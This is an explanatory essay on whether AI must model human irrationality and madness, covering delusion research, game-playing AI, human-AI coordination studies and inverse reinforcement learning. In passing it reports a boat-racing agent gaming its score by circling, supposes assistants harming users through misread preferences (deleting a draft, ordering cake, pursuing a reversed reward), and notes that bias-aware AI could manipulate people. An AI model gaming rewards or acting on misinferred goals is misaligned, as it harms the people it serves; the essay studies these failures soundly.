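# Must a Capable AI Understand Human Madness and Irrationality?

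## What would it mean for an AI to understand human madness?

People make mistakes that follow patterns. They overrate small risks, put off what they mean to do, and cling to beliefs after the reasons for them have gone. Some also break down more severely and lose contact with reality. An artificial intelligence (AI) that advises people or acts on their behalf will encounter both kinds of irrationality. Researchers in computer science, psychiatry and philosophy share the question of whether it must also understand them, and what "understand" could mean for a machine.

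People usually ask it as one question, but it bundles three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The superiority claim holds that an AI without a grasp of human irrationality would not be truly superior to people, however well it calculated. Its strength depends largely on what the AI is supposed to be superior at. The claim is more plausible for everything people do than for chess alone, because much of what people do is deal with other people, who are often unreasonable. Some writers go further and count irrationality among human strengths. Albert and Koubaa's *The coopetition of human intelligence and artificial intelligence* starts from the premise that people can never be as rational as AI, and so looks to the irrational part of the mind for what people bring to the competition.

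The safety claim is that an AI may end up harming people instead of helping them if it mistakes their errors for their goals. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast Human Compatible Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, who lost to the program AlphaGo. An observer who assumed Lee was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose, since he played losing moves. Russell argues that a machine has to take human limits into account when interpreting behaviour, which makes psychology part of building safe machines.

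The same worry applies to a common training method in which people compare an AI system's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. The method assumes that these preferences reflect what people intend, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns that it can therefore pass systematic human irrationality on to the system. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and want AI in high-stakes settings to reason in much the same way as its users and to report that reasoning faithfully. This is a separate demand, because an AI might understand human reasoning without copying it, just as a doctor can understand a patient's phobia without sharing it. Other people reject the safety claim outright. Some think that an AI can do without this knowledge, and others fear that a system that knows where human judgement fails would also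 know how to manipulate people.

The completeness claim is about whether a machine could fully understand human madness. Some people think it could in principle, and others think some part of madness will always be beyond it. Neither view settles the other two claims, because a machine might understand enough to keep people safe without understanding everything, or do harm despite understanding fully.

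### Irrationality and madness

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveyed the field and found no unified definition of rationality. A rational decision can mean the one closest to what a human would choose, the one with the best outcome, or one that gets a good outcome quickly. In the sense that matters for the three claims, a person is irrational when their beliefs or choices systematically depart from what their own evidence and goals support. Liking an odd hobby or making a slip of the hand is not irrational in this sense.

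A woman who wants to buy a flat resolves every month to save money, but each payday she spends it, then regrets doing so. Philosophers call this weakness of will. It is common in healthy people, as are biases such as loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

Madness is the everyday word for severe psychological breakdown. The clinical evidence on it is mostly about psychosis, a condition in which a person loses contact with reality, typically with delusions or hallucinations. In The Ideas Letter's *The Machine Will Never Say I'm Losing You*, a co-founder of the Icarus Project, a radical mental health network, describes his own episode. At 33 he lectured to psychiatric residents at Bellevue Hospital in New York. Two weeks later he returned in handcuffs after smashing satellite dishes on a Midtown Manhattan rooftop, convinced that he was intercepting alien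 transmissions. Some of the residents who had attended his lecture took notes on his case.

His conviction was a delusion, meaning a belief that a person holds firmly despite strong contrary evidence and that the person's culture does not explain. The glossary of the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, adds that the belief must be false and concern external reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) reports objections to both additions. A man's delusion that his wife is unfaithful can happen to be true, and a patient who believes that someone else inserts thoughts into his mind is not making a claim about external reality.

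It is harder to say what separates a delusion from an ordinary irrational belief. The encyclopedia sets out six answers. One is that delusions only resemble beliefs and lack core features such as guiding action. The others distinguish delusions by the loss of a shared world with the people nearby, behaviour that defies ordinary psychological expectations, harm to the person's wellbeing, diminished legal responsibility, or a faulty mechanism that produced the belief. Each answer fits some cases and misses others. Themes of jealousy and persecution, for example, are not especially baffling, and some people are worse off after they give up a delusion because they then have to face having been ill for years. The line is also blurred because delusion-like experiences, and the reasoning biases that might explain them, are widespread among people who are not patients.

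Even so, an argument about biases need not carry over to breakdown. Such arguments usually assume that a person has fairly stable goals and a roughly accurate picture of the situation, and that their actions depart from these in a regular way. The woman with the flat knows that she has overspent, and might welcome an app that locked the money away. The man on the roof would have rejected the correction, and might have seen the evidence against him as part of the plot. Data from other people may also be less useful for understanding delusions. Nearly everybody is loss-averse, so we can learn something about one person by studying others, whereas two people with delusions may share little beyond the diagnosis.

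Some philosophers think the difference between bias and madness goes deeper. In *Whereof One Cannot Speak*, Aftab interviews Richard Gipps, who argues in *On Madness* (2022) that we best understand a psychotic disturbance by seeing why the usual ways of making sense of it fail. If Gipps is right, a longer list of biases would not bring an AI closer to understanding madness. Other theories trace delusions to an exaggerated form of ordinary hasty judgement, which suggests that knowledge of biases could help. Because these views conflict, we can't extend conclusions about bias to madness without a separate argument.

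### Three kinds of understanding

Suppose a man is convinced that his neighbours signal to him with their curtains. He thinks half-drawn curtains at breakfast mean they know he is awake, and closed curtains at noon are a warning. *Can delusions be understood linguistically?* (Hinzen, Rosselló and McKenna, 2016) reproduces a standard classification under which his belief would be a delusion of misinterpretation, in which things seem to him specially arranged to carry a message. Understanding this man could mean any of three things.

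Predictive understanding is the ability to forecast what he will do or say, such as whether he will keep a log of the curtains, stop going out or hammer on the neighbours' door. A forecaster can start from past cases. *The content of delusions in a sample of South African Xhosa people* (Campbell, Sibeko and colleagues, 2017) analysed interviews with 200 people, nearly all of whom had schizophrenia. Of these, 105 believed that they were receiving special messages, mostly from television, and 127 believed that others were talking about them; 44 of the 127 named family, friends or neighbours. Only 22 described how they had reacted to the talk. Thirteen withdrew, eight became aggressive and one did nothing. The sample is small, but it suggests that the man with the curtains is somewhat more likely to withdraw than to become aggressive. A forecaster could predict this without knowing why he holds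 his belief.

Explanatory understanding means knowing what causes the man's thoughts and actions. According to an account from Lancaster University, stress makes people worried and suspicious, and it replaces their normal reasoning with snap decisions. In that state, a person misreads an ordinary event and has trouble thinking of another explanation. So when someone moves a curtain to let in more light, the man takes it as a signal.

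Researchers have suggested more specific causes. According to the aberrant salience account, a disturbance in the brain makes neutral events feel important. The psychologist Chris Frith proposed that patients misjudge other people's intentions. A third theory, "jumping to conclusions", rests on an experiment with two hidden jars of beads, one holding 85 black beads and 15 white, the other the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one jar until the subject is sure which jar it is. People with schizophrenia tend to decide after fewer draws than healthy people do. But Hinzen and colleagues point out that researchers have struggled to link either this haste or trouble reading intentions to whether a patient has delusions or how severe they are. This leaves the cause of the curtain man's belief uncertain.

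Empathic understanding means grasping from the inside how one experience or thought leads to the next. Suppose a man has been alone for weeks, and the street has begun to feel strange, as if something were about to happen. He looks up and sees a curtain twitch in a neighbour's window. Another person can follow him this far, and perhaps feel the small shock. It is much harder to follow him to the next step, where he is certain that the twitch is a message for him. The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers held that delusions do not emerge comprehensibly from a person's character or life. *Meaning and Diagnosis* (Adsett, 2015) nevertheless defends the place in psychiatry of what Jaspers called meaningful connections, against the view that mental illness is entirely a matter of brain chemistry. An account of the man's brain chemistry might explain why he finds hidden messages at all without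 explaining why he finds them in his neighbours' windows.

Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee having the others. A good forecaster may know nothing of causes, and a neuroscientist who knew the causes exactly might have no feeling for what the man is going through. PARRY, a 1972 program, could talk like a paranoid patient, but it isn't obvious which kind of understanding that takes, if any. These differences matter in medicine. *Understanding as a bottleneck for the data-driven approach to psychiatric science* (2023) argues that machine-learning models built from large volumes of patient data will not transform treatment unless psychiatry also attends to how patients understand their own illness.

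The three claims involve different kinds of understanding. Someone who says that a machine will never really understand madness usually means empathic understanding. The safety claim requires at least prediction, and probably some explanation too, because an AI can't tell a mistake from a wish without some idea of what produced the behaviour.

### Wants, planners and behaviour

Research on the safety claim uses three terms to describe this. A reward function is a numerical statement of what an agent wants. A policy is the agent's complete pattern of behaviour, meaning what it does in each situation. The planner is whatever turns the agent's wants into its behaviour. For the woman with the flat, the reward function puts a high value on savings, the planner includes her tendency to give in to temptation on payday, and the resulting policy is to spend the money when it comes in.

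Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as *p*(*R*) = *π*. The reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and the planner *p* maps *R* to the policy *π*. They say the planner "encodes all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human", including limits such as forgetfulness and false beliefs.

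An observer can see only the policy. The woman's bank account shows money arriving and leaving, and the same record would fit somebody who plans perfectly and prefers restaurants to flats. The formula has two unknowns on one side and one known quantity on the other, and the dispute over the safety claim is largely about how an AI could ever work out those unknowns.

The scheme also fits the curtain man, though less well. One could say that he wants what most people want, to live undisturbed, that the delusion is in his planner, and that keeping his blinds down all day is part of his policy. But psychosis may change a person's wants as well as how those wants lead to actions. He may now want things he would never have wanted before, such as an answer from the neighbours.

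### Language models and their training text

Many of the AI systems people talk to are language models. Developers first train a model to predict text. It estimates which word or piece of a word comes next in a passage, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers when the estimate is off. After many repetitions, developers train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. They don't have to program in a theory of the human mind, and whatever ability the model has to deal with human behaviour comes mostly from the text, together with the later training.

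That text already contains much writing about madness. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned collection of web pages, totaling 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), by subject and format. Health made up 6.5% of it, or about 13 billion tokens, though that category covers nutrition and veterinary science as well as mental health. Literature, which here means criticism, philosophy and similar writing, made up another 4.9%. The formats include discussion forums, personal blogs, memoirs, novels and research papers, and people write about their own or others' breakdowns in all of them.

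Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report similar results for a French collection in *Where Does the Signal Live?*. They found 18.9 million health pages among 360 million documents, about 5%. Their software labelled 2.2% of the health pages, roughly 400,000, as clinical cases, which are accounts of a single patient from first symptoms to outcome. These cases come from all branches of medicine, and neither study counted pages about psychosis separately, so the share that deals with madness is unknown. It is certainly not zero, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is itself a public web page and quotes a patient who heard "loud thoughts" and concluded that other people were putting them there to ruin the patient's life.

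### Two directions

The phrase "minds without human-like cognition", which often comes up in this debate, has two readings. In one, such a mind is trying to understand people. It has no childhood, no body that tires, and perhaps nothing like fear. The question is what it would need instead to make sense of a man who is afraid of curtains. Russell's remarks about Lee Sedol fall under this reading.

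People trying to understand an AI can also go wrong, in much the same way as the observer who thought that Lee wanted to lose. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that language models can look irrational even when they achieve the goals of their training, because people judge them by different measures. A confident false answer looks like a lapse of reason to someone who expects truth, but it looks less strange to someone who knows that the developers trained the system to produce likely text.

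Language models are hard to classify as either human-like or alien. Their construction resembles nothing in a human upbringing, but they learn from human writing, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* reports that they tend to pick up human biases in the process. Part of the dispute is how far such a system counts as a mind unlike ours, or as a mind at all.

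## Can an AI outperform people without modelling their irrationality?

In some tasks, an AI can be truly superior to people without understanding human irrationality, contrary to the superiority claim. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, helps explain which ones.

### Games where one side's loss is the other's gain

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or rock-paper-scissors, whatever one player wins the other loses. These games have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players swap sides.

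In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three gestures at random with equal probability. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Your move | Against rock (1/2) | Against paper (1/4) | Against scissors (1/4) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
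| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The equilibrium player chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often and so averages 0 points per round. A player who has noticed the opponent's habit and always plays paper averages 0.25. Ignoring the bias therefore gives up a quarter of a point per round, but it never leads to a loss on average. Exploiting the bias is riskier, because if the opponent catches on and switches to scissors, the paper player loses a point every round, while the equilibrium player still breaks even on average.

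The equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average in rock-paper-scissors because no move is a mistake against it. If the game had a fourth gesture that lost to the other three, the equilibrium strategy would stay the same, since a sensible player would never use the new gesture. But an opponent who did use it would lose a point each time. The equilibrium player would collect those points without knowing that the opponent favours that gesture, or why. Chess and poker, unlike rock-paper-scissors, offer many chances to make such mistakes.

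### Programs that learned without people

The programs that beat people at these games have often learned by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and learns to favour the moves that win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that was given the rules of chess but no human games. It began with random moves. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. During training, AlphaZero also discovered the twelve openings most popular with human players.

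Six-player poker is a harder case, because the equilibrium guarantee no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm explain why with a game in which lemonade sellers want to stand as far apart as possible around a ring. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and sellers who each work out a different one will probably end up bunched together. Their poker program, Pluribus, nevertheless beat elite professionals. It computed its basic strategy by self-play in eight days, using about $144 of computing time. It did not adapt to its opponents. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* quotes Brown as saying that it won even when the professionals had time to study its play and adjust.

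More recent programs have extended the pattern to games with far more hidden information. In Stratego, players cannot see the identities of each other's pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, had their program Ataraxos play 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. They told him in advance that it would not adapt to him, so he was free to look for weaknesses. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online war game in seven days on four graphics chips. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

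Both programs do represent their opponents in a way. Ataraxos estimates what the hidden pieces are, and the Generals.io program tracks the size of the enemy army to infer what is happening out of sight. But they learned to do this by playing against themselves, so they represent an opponent who plays as they do, and their training included nothing about how people tire or panic.

### A chess program that predicts blunders

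An AI can beat people at chess without modelling their mistakes, but it needs to model them to teach people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a neural network similar to AlphaZero's that was trained on human games played online, instead of through self-play, to predict the move a person will make, good or bad. The researchers trained nine versions, one for each band of player ratings, and each predicted best for players near its band. They also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder.

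*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia had picked up the human habit of favouring captures and checks over quieter moves that may be better. It did not show another documented human bias, against moving pieces backwards. A later version, *Maia-2* (2024), takes both players' skill into account and improved on the original most clearly in predicting errors and blunders.

In the terms introduced earlier, Maia has predictive understanding without much explanatory understanding. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) similarly notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a move. Predictive understanding does not make a program strong, since a network that imitates a weak player well will also play weakly. But it is useful to a coach, who needs to know which mistake a pupil is likely to make next.

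### Why a partner is different from an opponent

The equilibrium argument helps much less when two parties want the same thing, as a coach and pupil do. Suppose a hospital robot and a porter meet head-on in a narrow corridor several times a day. They pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and otherwise they collide. The rule, marked by arrows on the floor, is to keep right. The porter knows the rule and wants to get past, but out of habit he steps left nine times out of ten, and is annoyed with himself each time.

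A robot programmed to assume a rational partner will calculate that the porter has seen the arrows and will keep right. It therefore keeps right too and collides with him in nine meetings out of ten, and this continues as long as the assumption stays fixed. A robot that has counted which way he steps goes left instead and passes him nine times out of ten. A robot that tosses a coin collides with him half the time whatever he does, and no strategy can guarantee a better result without information about him. The coin toss is the equivalent of playing safe in rock-paper-scissors, which gave up a quarter of a point per round.

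Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the same contrast with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI assumes its human opponent will make the best move and expects 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI assumes its human partner will make the best move and expects 8 points, but the human makes a mistake and they get 1, the lowest possible score.

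Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe that research on interacting with irrational agents has concentrated on adversarial settings, and that it is unclear how well the methods carry over to cooperation. If the argument so far is right, adversarial settings are where understanding human irrationality matters least.

The counting robot doesn't need a model of why the porter steps left. He might have grown up with the opposite convention and never noticed the arrows. His behaviour then wouldn't be irrational, but the robot would have the same problem. Many of the failures reported in experiments on cooperation also come from mismatched conventions, and human error explains only some of the failures.

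### Sharing a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested their argument with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it up and deliver it for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained a simple imitation of human play on half the data. One AI practised with this imitation as its partner. Others practised with copies of themselves or with a population of AI partners.

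Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of AI. The AI that had practised with the imitation human scored higher than its rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. The self-play agents' failures resembled the one in the corridor. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually played as if everyone would go round in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited there for soup while their partner filled the bottom one.

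The gap was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. The researchers think this is because people learned to work around the AI, doing some of the modelling for it. They also found that using a human model can cause problems, as when a planning program that relied on the imitation got stuck in loops with a slightly different simulated human.

The study did not rule out another explanation, that practising with an erratic partner helped simply because it exposed the AI to more varied situations, and that human data had little to do with it. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent on many different kitchens.

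Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran a version of that test in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They built a generator that can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> kitchens and trained an agent across them with only itself as a partner. They had 80 people play in two kitchens that were new to the agent. The agent collided with people less than any rival did, and the players rated it the best partner, but a method trained specifically on those two kitchens scored higher. That method also used no human data, but its training partner acted partly at random.

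Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the kitchens and the partners while training an agent. The partners included half-trained agents, which cook badly. They also trained the agent to predict what would happen next in the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. In tests with 73 people, it scored highest, ahead of Jha and colleagues' method, and the researchers could read an estimate of its partner's skill from its internal state. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also report good results with people after exposing agents to a wide range of suboptimal partners.

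An AI can learn to play a cooking game with strangers without any data on how people play, though practice with incompetent, half-trained agents seems to help. But these agents are poor stand-ins for human irrationality in general, because the game gives people little opportunity to be loss-averse or to procrastinate.

Language models have recently done well at such games with a different method. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked them to write programs that could cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and let them test the code only against itself. In one kitchen from a newer version of Overcooked, where partners must settle on a convention as they play, standard self-play agents averaged 194 points with their usual partner but −30 with one from a separate training run. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, averaged 231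 and 218 respectively. However, the partners in this comparison were other programs, not people, and the models had learned from human writing, which contains a lot about how people work together.

### Allies in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, a board game of war in Europe, seven players compete for territory but can rarely make progress without temporary allies. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal their intentions only through their moves.

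In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, without any human games. It beat top human players in a two-player variant, averaging a score of 78% after a correction for luck. But a second program, trained solely to exploit DORA's weaknesses, won about 90% of its games against DORA. DORA was therefore superhuman without having reached an equilibrium, and its human opponents had not found the weaknesses that the second program exploited.

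Seven equally skilled players would each average a score of about 14.3%. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, earned 11.0%, while a single SearchBot among six DORAs earned 1.1%. Among six copies of a DORA from a separate training run, DORA earned between 3% and 8%. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run settled on its own conventions. An attack and the order supporting it must match exactly, so two good players with different conventions can fail to coordinate.

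In a second study, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained a network to imitate human players. Then, in self-play, they had each simulated player maximise *u* − *λD*, where *u* is the expected score, *D* measures how far the player's policy departs from the imitation, and *λ* sets the penalty for departing. A larger *λ* makes a player behave more like a human and pursue points less. Their program, Diplodocus, learned among players with a range of *λ* values but used a small *λ* for its own play.

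Diplodocus was tested in a series of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program playing against six humans. Among the 43 players with at least five games, the better of two versions of Diplodocus ranked first, with an average score of 27%, and DORA ranked 32nd, with 13%. The margins of error are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but it performed at least at expert level.

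Another program in the tournament had learned the best response to the bare imitation network, and it came sixth with 23%. Such networks tend to play worse than the people they copy. The researchers suggest that Diplodocus did better partly because it allowed for people making fewer terrible moves than the imitation network predicts. The tournament alone doesn't clearly show which program is stronger, but it suggests that an AI can lose points by expecting too much irrationality as well as too little.

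### Mathematics and driving

Proving a theorem involves no opponent or partner, and whether the proof holds doesn't depend on anyone's mistakes. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Chirra and colleagues point to another breakthrough, in which roughly 10,000 AI agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

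These results show that AI can do mathematics at the highest level, but they don't clearly show that it can do so without a model of people. The systems are language models trained on human text, so they may also have learned about human reasoning and its failures. AlphaZero is better evidence that an AI can excel without such a model, because it learned from no human examples.

Everyone on the road wants to avoid a crash, and everyone depends on conventions that other people sometimes break. Waymo's driverless cars have to anticipate pedestrians who step out without looking and drivers who miss a red light. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It would be surprising if cars that assumed everyone else was rational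 did this well. But the figure doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from anticipating other people's errors and how much from never being drunk, tired or distracted.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The officers were acting rationally and blocking the road on purpose, so a better model of human error would not have kept the car behind them.

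### Superior in the sense that matters?

In poker and Stratego, the AI played against people but didn't need their cooperation. These cases don't quite fit a reply that someone who holds the superiority claim could make, that an AI superior only where people are absent is not superior in the sense that matters. It also seems wrong to say that mathematics doesn't matter, because a proof is no less valuable if the system that found it would be bad at living with people.

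The reply is stronger when it concerns the range of tasks an AI can do. Zhang and colleagues remark that AI may have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but "we are still left doing our own dishes". A household robot would have to help many different people in different homes. An AI that couldn't do that might still be a brilliant specialist, but it would outperform people only in a narrow range of tasks.

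Even so, this doesn't establish the superiority claim as stated. In the cooperative games, the AI needed to predict its partner's actions well, whether they came from a mistake or just a different convention. Prediction was often enough, and some agents learned to cooperate with people by practising only with other machines.

None of these experiments tested madness. The players had rules and a clear aim, such as delivering soup. The man who reads messages in his neighbours' curtains might not see that he and a robot he meets in a corridor share the problem of getting past each other. If he came to believe that the robot was following him, he could take it as further evidence even when the robot stepped aside, and a count of his past steps would predict his next one poorly.

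## Can an AI learn what people want without a model of their mistakes?

In the corridor and kitchen examples, the person's goal was obvious, and the AI only had to predict what they would do. But an assistant often has to work out what its user wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program could predict this person's smoking almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they value. The strongest technical argument for the safety claim starts from this gap between what people do and what they want.

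### Inferring wants from behaviour

Developers can easily make mistakes when they write down what an AI should aim for. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. It never finished the course, because it could score highly by crashing round in circles. Writing down everything a person cares about would be much harder than stating the aim of a boat race.

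Another option is to train the AI to copy people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that imitation works well when data is abundant and new situations resemble the old ones. But the AI would also copy people's mistakes, such as the smoker's habit of buying cigarettes.

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to avoid both problems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. The inverse method starts with a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. The AI can then pursue the same goals in new situations, perhaps better than the person does.

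To work backwards in this way, the AI needs an assumption about the planner, which turns wants into behaviour. It can't assume that people always choose the best option, because a single slip would contradict that. Most researchers therefore assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality:

*P*(*a*) ∝ exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a*))

Here *P*(*a*) is the probability that the person takes action *a*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking that action in situation *s*, which includes the immediate reward and the reward the person can expect later if they choose well from then on. The function exp raises *e*, about 2.72, to the power in brackets, and ∝ means "is proportional to". *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At *β* = 0 they choose at random, and they make fewer mistakes as *β* increases. If two options are worth 6 and 5, the person picks the better one 73% of the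 time at *β* = 1 and 99% of the time at *β* = 5.

Developers use the same idea when they train language models on people's comparisons of answers. As *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* explains, they usually assume that the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends on *β* times the difference in reward, with the same *β* for every comparison.

The formula allows only for random mistakes. A noisily rational person choosing between two options picks the better one at least half the time. An AI that relies on the formula will therefore conclude that people want whatever they usually choose.

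### Cake today or health tomorrow

Many human mistakes are systematic. One example is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is available now. A simple way to model it is to divide a reward *r* by 1 + *d*, where *d* is the delay in days.

Suppose a man passes a cake counter at work every day. Eating a slice is worth 6 to him, and he enjoys it immediately. Skipping it is worth 10, but he doesn't feel the health benefit until the next day.

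| When he decides | Value of cake | Value of health | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 | Health |
| On the day | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 | Cake |

Every day he resolves to skip cake the next day, and then he eats it anyway. The rewards stay at 6 and 10 throughout.

Suppose an AI watches him in the canteen so that it can take over ordering his lunch. It assumes that he is noisily rational and has no present bias. If he chooses between the values 6 and 5 with *β* = 1, he will eat cake on 73% of days. From that figure and the same *β*, the AI will infer that he values cake one point more than health, when he actually values it four points less. It will then order the cake, and watching him for longer will make it more confident in the wrong answer.

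The AI could also look at his resolutions, but it would still need the right model to make sense of them. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which each day of delay multiplies the value of any reward by the same factor. Under that assumption, the passage of time can't change whether the man prefers cake or health. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites proofs that this is the only form of discounting that never reverses a preference as time passes. An AI that assumes exponential discounting would have to dismiss either the man's resolutions or his lunches as noise.

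Looking for the wrong bias can be just as bad. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An AI that blamed the missed deadline on present bias might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

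An AI can also be wrong about what options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot watches a shopper who can't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits. If the robot doesn't account for this, it infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the extreme case, such an error pushes the robot towards the opposite of the true reward.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

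Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an AI can never work out people's biases from data alone, however much it collects. They assume ideal conditions, in which the AI already knows a person's whole policy and so can perfectly predict what they will do in every situation. The AI then only has to split that policy into a planner and a reward function.

Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the person's actual behaviour. The man in the canteen might want health, cake or something unrelated to food, and a planner that ignores what he wants could produce the same lunches in each case.

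A cautious AI can't avoid this problem by choosing a course of action that is fairly good whatever the person wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann show using an earlier result. They measure harm as regret, which is how far an outcome falls short of the best one available. Suppose the best course of action scores 10 on some reward function, the worst scores 0, and the AI picks one that scores 7. Its regret is 3. But if the person wants exactly the opposite, the same course of action scores −7 and the best scores 0, so the regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 whichever course of action the AI picks, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. The AI's regret is therefore always at least half the maximum under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

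Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. A planner that ignores what the person wants sounds contrived, so we might expect the principle to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. For the man in the canteen, they would compare explanations like these:

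| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| He wants health but is biased towards the present | Pursues what he wants, with present bias | Health above cake |
| He wants nothing | Produces his actual behaviour whatever he wants | 0 for everything |
| He wants exactly what he does | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else |
| He is against exactly what he does | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else |
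| He wants to be unhealthy but works against himself | Pursues the opposite of what he wants, with present bias | Cake above health |

Most people would choose the top explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate pairs, and all three are very simple. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. A degenerate pair is roughly that program plus a line or two.

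The sensible explanation is more complex because it has to specify how large his biases are and when they apply. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would need many details like this. A preference for simplicity would therefore lead the AI away from the sensible explanation.

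The last explanation in the table reverses both what the man wants and how he pursues it. The two reversals cancel out, so his behaviour stays the same. Reversing something takes very little extra code, so the sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. An AI that settled on the opposite would predict the man's lunches perfectly but would try to damage his health.

To choose between these explanations, the AI needs assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They compare this need to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

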